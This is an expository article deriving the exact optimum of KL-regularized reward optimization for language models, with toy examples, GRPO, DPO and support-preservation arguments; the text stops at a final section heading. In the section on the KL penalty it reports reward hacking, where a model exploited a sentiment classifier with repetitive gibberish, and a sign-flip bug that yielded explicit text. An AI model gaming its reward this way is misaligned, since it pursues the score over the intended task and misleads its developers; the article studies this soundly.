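# KL-regularized reward optimization as exponential reweighting of a reference policy

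## What is being optimised, and over what?

Most current language models go through a stage of reinforcement learning. The developer takes a model that already predicts text well, samples its answers to a large set of prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In KL-regularised reward optimisation, the developer also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The resulting objective has an exact solution, so one can derive what completely successful training would produce and compare it with the models developers actually obtain.

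### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model operates on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program draws one token, appends it and repeats until the response ends. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on the method, start from this identity:

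π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Let x be the prompt and y a response of T tokens. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give a response with probability 0.02. Long responses have very small probabilities even when each token is nearly certain. For example, a thousand tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.00004. Most of the calculations therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

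In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is an entire response, so a policy is a model viewed as a distribution π(y|x) over whole responses y to a prompt x. The whole response is the natural unit because it usually gets a score only once it is complete. Changing the probability of an early token changes the probability of every response that continues from it.

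Training changes the policy π, and the penalty measures its distance from a reference policy π_ref, which stays fixed. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning, and in most of the studies discussed here it is also the reference policy, but the two can differ. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, describes an iterative variant that resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty no longer measures distance from the base model.

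The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives probability above zero. A response with probability one in a trillion belongs to the support, although nobody will see it in practice. The "effective support" is the narrower set of responses likely enough to appear in a stated number of samples.

### Where the reward comes from

A reward r(x, y) is a number assigned to a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this number comes from a second model trained to predict human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, then fitted a reward model so that the chosen continuation would tend to score highest. For stylistic tasks, such as continuing a story in a happy tone, 5,000 such comparisons gave good results. The reward model then scored about two million sampled responses during training, far more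 than people could practically have read.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model, which imitates judgement, with a verification function. In mathematics this function compares the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code against unit tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A policy's average reward on a prompt is then its accuracy, meaning the total probability it places on correct responses. *F-GRPO* (2026) calls this the per-prompt success probability.

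Automatic verifiers make mistakes too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a noisy channel that sometimes rejects correct answers and sometimes accepts incorrect ones. A verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards a response that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. "Correct" in RLVR therefore means "accepted by the verifier", and the mathematics below takes that result as given.

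### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a policy from its reference is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π||π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and a trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The first response is now 1.8 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588. The second is a fifth as likely, and the logarithm of 0.2 is −1.609. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities. It equals 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

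The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Swapping the two policies in this example gives 0.51. The order matters because the average runs over the trained policy's responses. Raising a response's probability from 0.5 to 1 gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas raising it from 0.001 to 1 gives about 6.9. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability and the trained policy gives it any positive probability, the divergence is infinite.

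Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so training programs estimate it. They sample responses from the policy in training, compute the log-probability of each under that policy and the reference policy, and average the differences. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert adds that practitioners watch this estimate during a run because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

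### The objective, and why it has a penalty

With these pieces in place, the objective for a prompt x is to choose the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π||π_ref)

where E_π denotes the average over responses drawn from π. Training averages this quantity over many prompts. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, observes that the same form serves for RLHF and RLVR, which differ only in the source of r. He also cautions that many practical algorithms optimise approximations to it. The exact maximiser is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the result renormalised, which the next section derives.

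The weight β sets how much the expected reward must rise to justify moving away from the reference. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, increasing the KL divergence by one nat improves the objective only if it raises accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Ziegler and colleagues apply the same penalty to each response by training on the modified reward r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. At β = 0.1, a response three times as likely as under the reference loses about 0.11 from its reward, and one half as likely gains about 0.07.

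Values of β from different papers can't be compared directly, because doubling both the reward and β leaves the best policy unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 on two summarisation tasks, with a reward model scaled to have variance 1 under the reference. For the style tasks, they varied β during training to reach a chosen divergence, since runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Their target for positive sentiment was 10 nats, which means that the tuned policy's responses were, in geometric average, about 22,000 times as likely under that policy as under the reference.

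Researchers added the KL penalty to RLHF because reward models make errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard argument that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit these errors. The reward model is fitted to a limited set of texts, often samples from the reference policy, and its scores are least reliable on texts unlike those.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages of fiction, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and no KL penalty. It produced the same string of repeated words, including "easily" and "instantly", after quite different passages, and the classifier rated the results 99.97% positive on average. Adding a bonus for varied output made the text slightly more varied, but it was still gibberish. The run had nothing tying the model to natural language, which is what the reference policy provides. The penalty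 was therefore part of the task definition. Labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the KL term had to keep it coherent and on topic.

The KL penalty offers no protection against a reward that favours the wrong outputs. In another run by the same team, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. The instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, which was not gibberish. The case for the penalty is also weaker when a program checks the answer, because the policy has less to exploit, and according to Lambert many recent RLVR recipes leave it out.

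### GRPO

The objective specifies a goal but not a method for reaching it. Most methods in use are policy-gradient methods, which sample responses from the current policy and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, or lower it if the reward falls short. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used, commonly uses a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and instead uses the average reward of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt.

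Suppose a group contains eight responses, of which two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct response an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the reward has no effect on the update for that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and added the KL penalty directly to the training loss instead of deducting it from the reward.

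### Pass@k and the question behind the subject

Accuracy on a single attempt does not clearly separate problems a model never solves from those it solves occasionally. The measure pass@k, first used to evaluate code generation, separates them by giving the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For independent samples with success probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem solved once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@256 of about 0.92. The model does not have to recognise which response is correct, so pass@k measures what a policy can reach but is a poor measure of how useful it is to someone who needs one answer.

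Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning adds new responses or only redistributes probability among those the base model already gives. People expect it to add new ones largely because programs trained by reinforcement learning found new strategies in games such as Go and surpassed the best human players. If training only redistributes probability, it should raise pass@1 but leave pass@k at large k roughly unchanged or lower. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported a similar pattern, in which reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over K samples but not pass@K.

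GRPO's handling of hard problems gives one reason to expect redistribution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every sample for a problem fails, the algorithm has no successful response to reinforce. At a success rate of one in a hundred, slightly more than half of all groups of 64 samples contain no success. The matter is in dispute, though, because the same paper reports higher pass@256 once a stronger teacher supplies a few worked solutions to problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and it cites other work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning also widened the range of solvable problems.

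Part of the dispute is over whether a "new" response must have zero probability under the base model or can merely be too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. Yue and colleagues concede that with an extremely large number of samples k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, so they base their argument on values of k such as 128 and 1,024.

### A toy prompt

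An example with one prompt and five possible responses makes most of these distinctions exact. Each letter stands for one complete response, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem. The reward is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

| Response | Verdict | Reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1 | 0.30 |
| B | correct | 1 | 0.02 |
| C | wrong | 0 | 0.50 |
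| D | wrong | 0 | 0.18 |
| E | correct | 1 | 0 |

The most likely response, C, is wrong. A and B are both correct, and the reference policy gives A often and B once in fifty attempts. E is also correct but has probability zero under the reference policy, so it lies outside the policy's support. The exact zero is an idealisation, since a real model usually assigns a tiny probability even to responses it never produces in practice.

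The reference policy's accuracy is 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32. Its divergence from itself is zero, so it scores 0.32 on the objective at every value of β. Training is worthwhile only if it produces a policy that scores higher.

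## Why is the optimum the reference policy times exp(reward/β)?

At β = 0.5, the best policy for the toy prompt scores about 0.557 on the objective, compared with 0.32 for the reference policy. We can calculate the best score without training or search, because a few lines of algebra turn the objective into a constant minus the policy's distance from one particular distribution. The best policy is that distribution, since its distance is zero.

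### The derivation

Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The total Z is the partition function, a name from statistical physics, and π* is the tilted policy. So far this is only a definition. To see why π* is optimal, write the objective for an arbitrary policy π as a single sum:

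J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = β Σ_y π(y) log [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

By the definition of π*, the numerator is Z π*(y). Substituting gives

J(π) = β Σ_y π(y) log [Z π*(y) / π(y)]

Since Z is the same for every response and the probabilities π(y) sum to one, log Z comes out of the sum. What remains is a KL divergence with a minus sign:

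J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, as shown by applying log t ≤ t − 1 to t = π*(y)/π(y), and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the maximum value is β log Z.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out, in a proof for language-model agents, that the same argument underlies variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a probability distribution that is hard to compute. Dymetman (2026) stresses in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that the argument requires only algebra and the non-negativity of KL, with no calculus. Fan derives the same formula with the more familiar method of a Lagrange multiplier, which enforces the condition that probabilities sum to one. This method finds a point where the derivative is zero, and Fan then needs the concavity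 of the objective to show that this point is the unique maximum.

The identity also shows exactly how far any other policy falls short of the best score: β times its KL divergence from π*. On the toy prompt at β = 0.5, Z is 3.04, so the best score is 0.5 × log 3.04, or 0.557. A policy that always gives response A is correct every time, but its divergence from the reference is log(1/0.3), about 1.20 nats, so it scores 1 − 0.5 × 1.20 = 0.40. Its shortfall of about 0.16 is half its KL divergence from π*.

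### What the result assumes

Z must be finite. It always is when the reward has an upper limit r_max, as a 0/1 reward does, because Z then cannot exceed exp(r_max/β). If the reward has no upper limit, Z can be infinite. Suppose a response of n tokens has reference probability 1/2ⁿ and earns reward n. At β = 1 the terms of Z are (e/2)ⁿ, which grow with n, so the sum diverges. Favoring longer and longer responses then raises the objective without limit, so no best policy exists. Capping response length makes the set of responses finite, which keeps Z finite.

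The derivation also treats each prompt as a separate problem with its own Z(x). Training maximises an average over prompts, which is equivalent to maximising each prompt's term separately if the policy for one prompt can change without affecting the policy for another. A table with one row of probabilities per prompt allows this, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that helps on one may hurt on another.

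The derivation maximises over all distributions, including many that no network of a given size can represent. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove a version of the result for a restricted family of policies in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. The term β log Z is still constant, so the highest-scoring policy in the family is the one with the smallest KL(π||π*), averaged over prompts when there are many.

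This is the "reverse" KL, which averages over the trained policy's responses. It heavily penalises putting probability on responses that π* makes very unlikely, but only fairly lightly penalises leaving out responses that π* could give. If a network could give only one response to the toy prompt, the best choice would be A, with a divergence of log(1/0.728), or 0.32 nats. The "forward" divergence KL(π*||π), which averages over π*'s responses, would be infinite for the same policy because π* gives B, C and D some probability and the policy gives them none.

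Fan shows that supervised training on samples from the reference policy, with each sample weighted by exp(r/β), minimises the forward KL divergence from π*. At β = 0.5, a correct sample would get 7.4 times the weight of a wrong one. Minimising forward KL and minimising reverse KL both lead to π* if the network can represent it, but can lead to different policies if it cannot. In either case, gradient-based training is not guaranteed to find the best policy the network can represent.

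### Reading the formula

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z. In logarithms,

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

The optimum shifts the reference policy's log-odds between two responses by the difference in their rewards divided by β. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt therefore doesn't change the optimum, and two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds. In the toy prompt, the reference policy makes A 15 times as likely as B. Both are correct and have equal rewards, so A stays 15 times as likely at every β.

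With a 0/1 reward, all correct responses gain the same factor e^(1/β) over all wrong ones. If p is the reference policy's accuracy on the prompt and p* the tilted policy's, then

p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

At β = 0.5 the factor is e², about 7.39. It raises the toy prompt's odds of a correct response from 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 to 3.48, which is an accuracy of 77.7%. On a harder prompt, where the reference policy is right 1% of the time, the same factor raises accuracy only to about 7%.

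The table gives the tilted policy for the toy prompt at several values of β. Response E has probability zero at every value because its reference probability is zero, and multiplying zero by a weight such as 7.39 gives zero.

| β | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Accuracy | KL from reference (nats) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 |
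| 1 | 0.526 | 0.035 | 0.323 | 0.116 | 0.561 | 0.123 | 0.438 |
| 0.5 | 0.728 | 0.049 | 0.164 | 0.059 | 0.777 | 0.440 | 0.557 |
| 0.1 | 0.937 | 0.062 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.9999 | 1.138 | 0.886 |
| → 0 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.139 | 1 |

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response, so the tilted policy approaches the reference policy. For large β, the tilted policy's accuracy exceeds the reference policy's accuracy p by roughly p(1 − p)/β. A weak tilt therefore raises accuracy most on prompts the reference policy gets right about half the time, and very little on prompts it almost always passes or fails.

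As β shrinks towards zero, the total probability of the wrong responses goes to zero and the correct ones keep their relative proportions. The limit is the reference policy conditioned on the response being correct, which gives A probability 0.30/0.32 = 0.9375 and B probability 0.02/0.32 = 0.0625. With a graded reward, the limit keeps only the highest-scoring responses within the reference policy's support. In the correct-or-wrong case, the KL divergence from the reference policy rises towards log(1/0.32), about 1.14 nats, which is the divergence of the conditioned policy.

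The ranking of responses can change as β decreases. A overtakes C, the most likely response under the reference policy, once β falls below 1.96. B starts out 25 times less likely than C and overtakes it only below 0.31, so at β = 0.5 the tilted policy still gives the wrong response C more than three times as often as the correct response B.

### One token at a time

The formula reweights whole responses, but a language model has to choose its next token before it knows how the response will end. To find the tilted policy's next-token probabilities, add up π* over all responses that begin with a given prefix. The sum is the reference probability of the prefix multiplied by V(prefix)/Z, where

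V(prefix) = the average of exp(r/β) over responses that the reference policy completes from that prefix

Dividing the sum for a prefix plus one more token by the sum for the prefix alone gives

π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

The tilt multiplies each token's reference probability by the expected value of exp(r/β) over its continuations, then divides by V(prefix) to renormalise. For an empty prefix, V is the partition function Z.

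Suppose responses A and C in the toy prompt both begin with the token "Let", and B and D both begin with "Since". The reference policy starts with "Let" 80% of the time, and 37.5% of those responses are correct. Only 10% of the responses that start with "Since" are correct. At β = 0.5, V is 3.40 after "Let" and 1.64 after "Since", so the tilted policy raises the probability of "Let" from 0.80 to 0.89. This shift comes entirely from what tends to follow each token, since neither token earns any reward itself.

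After "Since", the tilted policy raises the probability of continuing to B from 0.10 to 0.45. B's overall probability is 0.108 × 0.451 = 0.049, as in the table. A policy with the right next-token probabilities at every step therefore reproduces the tilt over whole responses exactly.

Computing V exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. V can be estimated by sampling, but when correct continuations are rare, most small samples contain none, so the estimate misses their contribution. A network that represented the tilted policy would have to account for V in its next-token probabilities without enumerating the continuations each time.

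V uses the average of exp(r/β), not the exponential of the average reward, so one excellent continuation among many poor ones can dominate the average. Levine (2018) warns in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on a more general form of the method, that such an average produces risk-seeking behaviour when the environment is random. An agent may choose a dangerous action because of a small chance of a large reward.

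When a model is only writing text, this optimism does no harm. Appending a token has a deterministic result, and all later randomness comes from the policy, which the tilt also steers towards good continuations. If the response includes a web search or a message from another person, the policy doesn't control part of the sequence. Tilting the whole sequence would then require making favourable search results more likely, which no choice of tokens can do. Levine avoids this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimising only the actions.

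### Where the result came from

Control theorists worked out this mathematics more than a decade before language-model developers adopted it. They wanted to steer a system that moves randomly even when left alone, while keeping the total penalty as low as possible. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov let the controller rescale the system's transition probabilities and penalised their KL divergence from the uncontrolled ones. The optimal probability of moving to a state is the uncontrolled probability multiplied by an exponential of that state's future value, and renormalised. This is the next-token form above, with states in place of prefixes.

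Choosing the best action at each step normally makes the equation for future value nonlinear. But in Todorov's problem, the exponential of the value obeys a linear equation, just as V(prefix) is a weighted average of V over the prefix's possible next tokens. Todorov used this to approximate shortest paths through a graph by solving an eigenvalue problem. Control in this problem can't produce transitions that are impossible without it.

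Kappen had obtained a related result in 2005 for systems that move continuously. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) then stated the theory in terms of whole trajectories. The optimal distribution is the uncontrolled one multiplied by the exponential of minus the cost, and the lowest achievable cost is −log Z. In one example, a tower of four blocks must be moved to a new position on a ring. The solution gives equal probability to moving the first block left or right, because both routes are equally good. This kind of optimum keeps the original system's randomness wherever the options have equal cost, just as the optimum for the toy prompt keeps both A and B.

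In reinforcement learning, *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altun, 2010) limited how much information a policy could lose in an update and derived an exact update step. The paper credited the idea to 2003 work by Bagnell and Schneider. Levine's 2018 tutorial brought several such approaches together under the name "control as inference". It adds an artificial yes-or-no variable to the model that marks a step as optimal with probability exp(reward), then computes which actions are likely given that every step was optimal. The resulting distribution has the same exponential form, with a uniform distribution over actions in place of the reference policy.

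*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) defines reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system, and argues that Levine's framing has a clear shortcoming. The closed form for language models has a similar gap, because it takes the reward of every response as given and includes no method for finding which responses score well.

Jaques and colleagues brought KL control to language models in work from 2017 onwards. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues say that Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimal policy briefly in 2019, without deriving it or citing a source, and that their own 2022 paper gave a proof. Dymetman writes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered the earlier results independently.

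### The Bayesian reading

The tilted policy has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and renormalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Training with a KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, because it searches for the network closest to that posterior.

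Because exp(r/β) can exceed 1, it is not always a literal likelihood. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the toy prompt fixes this without changing π*. At β = 0.5, correct responses then have likelihood 1 and wrong ones e⁻², about 0.135. The tilted policy is the posterior over responses after observing a signal that always occurs for correct responses and occurs 13.5% of the time for wrong ones. A smaller β makes the signal more reliable, and as β approaches 0, it matches the verifier's output.

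We can use the same numbers to sample from π* without training. We draw responses from the reference policy, keep every correct one, and keep each wrong one with probability 0.135. About 41% of the responses survive, and they follow π* exactly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley value this separation between the target distribution and the method of reaching it. A disappointing result may come from a badly chosen target or from training that failed to approximate a good one, and these problems need different fixes.

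They also draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone concentrates all probability on the highest-scoring responses, and they cite resulting losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. They point out that other methods of matching a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. In their view, KL-regularised training succeeds because it approximates a target distribution.

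The case depends on wanting a distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that even with a perfect reward, one would not want a model to produce only the single best text. One objection is that a developer who wants variety can reward it directly, and that a question with one best answer doesn't call for randomness. Korbak and colleagues partly accept this for tasks such as translation, but answer that a full distribution also conveys how uncertain the model is. For a mathematics problem with a reliable verifier, the objection seems stronger to me, because at β = 0.5 the optimal policy for the toy prompt still gives a wrong response 22% of the time.

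The "evidence" here differs from evidence in ordinary Bayesian inference, where the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose. Here the developer chooses the likelihood by choosing r and β, which is why Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on settings such as β.

Bai and colleagues found that, throughout RLHF training, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Reweighting the reference policy by exp(reward/β) gives the same relationship for small departures from it, with average reward rising by about σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed, the formula is exact at any distance. This makes the observation less surprising, but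 it does not explain why a policy partway through training should behave like a reweighted one.

Practical runs may stop well before they reach π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian result but notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, the penalty increased reward under the learned reward model but did not increase the true reward. The posterior is the policy that training with a penalty would produce if it converged. A run stopped early need not produce any of the tilted policies between the reference policy and π*.

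### Reading a reward off a policy

The formula turns a reward into an optimal policy, and it also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

For the toy prompt at β = 0.5, the tilted policy gives β log(0.728/0.30) = 0.443 for response A and β log(0.164/0.50) = −0.557 for response C. These values differ by 1, exactly as the rewards do. Adding β log Z = 0.557 to each recovers the rewards, 1 and 0.

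*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method (DPO) based on this inversion. Estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, but DPO doesn't need it because it trains on human comparisons between responses. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to model such comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels.

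This leaves a formula for human preferences that contains only the policy and the reference. DPO adjusts the policy to fit this formula to a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The update is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

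Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant doesn't change the optimal policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can represent each class of rewards that differ only by such constants.

The inversion shows that any policy π with the same support as the reference is the exact optimum for the reward β log(π/π_ref), which makes Z equal to 1. Almost any trained model is therefore a reweighted version of its base model under some reward, and that description can be wrong only if the reward is fixed in advance. A fixed 0/1 reward is a demanding test, because responses with the same reward must keep their relative probabilities. If training on the toy prompt put A at 0.99 and B at 0.001, A would be 990 times as likely as B instead of 15 times, which no value of β could produce.

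## Can the optimum produce anything the reference policy cannot?

The tilt multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, a finite positive number. Response E has zero probability under the reference policy, so it stays at zero for every β, even with a reward of a million. Positive probabilities also stay positive, so when the reward is bounded, the tilted policy has exactly the same support as the reference policy. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on a class of models that mostly generate images, includes this fact in its proof of the formula.

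The KL penalty excludes E because a policy that gives E any probability has infinite divergence from the reference, so its score is minus infinity. This exclusion depends on the direction of the divergence. A penalty on KL(π_ref||π) would average over the reference policy's responses, which never include E. If E's reward were 2 instead of 1, the best policy under that penalty at β = 0.5 would give E a probability of 0.67.

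### Diversity among correct responses

A and B have equal rewards, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and A stays 15 times as likely as B. Under a 0/1 reward, the tilt therefore increases the total probability of the correct responses without changing their probabilities relative to each other.

The reward alone doesn't determine those shares, because always giving A, always giving B and choosing between them at random all produce perfect accuracy. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the KL penalty makes the best policy unique. In the toy prompt, always giving A has a divergence of 1.20 nats from the reference, always giving B has 3.91, and an even split has 1.87. The 15-to-1 split has 1.14, the lowest possible for a policy that is always correct.

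Researchers disagree about whether this protects against mode collapse, in which a model concentrates nearly all its output on one or a few responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the policy cannot collapse, on the grounds that the optimum gives every action some probability if the reference policy does. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (cited in *A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025), states the opposite view in its title.

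The proof is correct, but it guarantees only a positive probability, which can be very small. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy gives A 94% of the probability and C about 0.01%. The optimum also preserves any imbalance among the reference policy's correct responses. If the reference writes one kind of correct proof 99 times as often as another, the optimum does the same.

Graded rewards can make the concentration much worse. If a reward model scored A just 0.1 higher than B, the ratio of A's probability to B's would rise from 15 to about 183 at β = 0.04, the coefficient used in *DeepSeekMath*. The optimum would amplify the difference in scores even if it were only noise in the reward model.

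*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes towards collapse, and that the KL penalty merely opposes this pressure and so needs careful tuning. That doesn't describe the exact optimum for a 0/1 reward, where the correct responses A and B earn the same reward and the penalty alone sets the ratio of their probabilities. Any further loss of variety among correct responses must come from the training process.

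*SAGE* (2026) similarly objects that the multiplicative form systematically neglects rare but correct responses. In the toy prompt, B's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0625 as β approaches zero, but A remains 15 times as likely as B because the two have the same reward. For them to be equally likely at β = 0.1, B would need 0.1 × log 15, or about 0.27, more reward than A. A developer who wants unusual solutions to become more likely relative to common ones therefore has to reward them specifically or change the reference policy.

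*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several penalties on a small set of actions, where it could compute the objective exactly. It measured how often the trained policy was correct and how far its distribution over correct actions had moved from the reference policy's. The paper's own penalty, CoKL, gave the best trade-off, while the others, including reverse KL, either lost accuracy or moved further from the reference. If all correct actions earned the same reward, the exact optimum under reverse KL would have the same distribution over correct actions as the reference policy, at any β. Any change in that distribution in the reverse-KL runs would then indicate that training had not reached the optimum.

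### Very rare responses

The argument about E is weak for real language models because they have no exact zeros. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every string of tokens has positive probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* assumes a base model of this kind. Support preservation then rules nothing out, because the support contains every possible response.

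In practice, the answer depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has only one correct response, and the reward is 0 or 1. The table compares the chance of seeing that response in 16 samples from the reference policy with its probability in the exact optimum.

| Reference probability | Chance of appearing in 16 samples | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
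|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 in 100 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 in 10,000 | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.6 in 100 million | 0.002% | 33% |

So the optimum can turn a response that almost never occurs into the usual one, and the change is abrupt as β falls. The one-in-a-million response reaches 50% when 1/β = log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, or β ≈ 0.072. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) also compares reward advantage with prior rarity to explain why reward training can produce seemingly sudden changes in behaviour.

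Training can't reinforce the response until the policy samples it. A developer would need about 693,000 samples from the reference policy, or about 43,000 groups of 16 for this one prompt, to have a 50% chance of seeing it once. So although the optimal policy at β = 0.05 almost always answers this prompt correctly, a realistic run would probably never receive a reward on it.

The effective support makes this precise once we fix a number of samples n and a threshold. One reasonable choice is to include a response if it has at least a 50% chance of appearing in n samples, which requires a probability of roughly 0.69/n or more per sample. In the toy prompt, B has a 28% chance of appearing in 16 samples, so it is outside the effective support at n = 16. The chance rises to 73% with 64 samples, which puts B inside the effective support.

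Effective support is harder to measure than to define. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper bound on a model's chance of solving a problem that it has repeatedly failed. After 8,192 independent failures, the 95% upper bound is about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. If the base model's success probability were that high, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 would solve the problem 89% of the time. The optimum may therefore often solve a problem that the base model never solved in a large test.

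### What the theorems in *The Invisible Leash* assume

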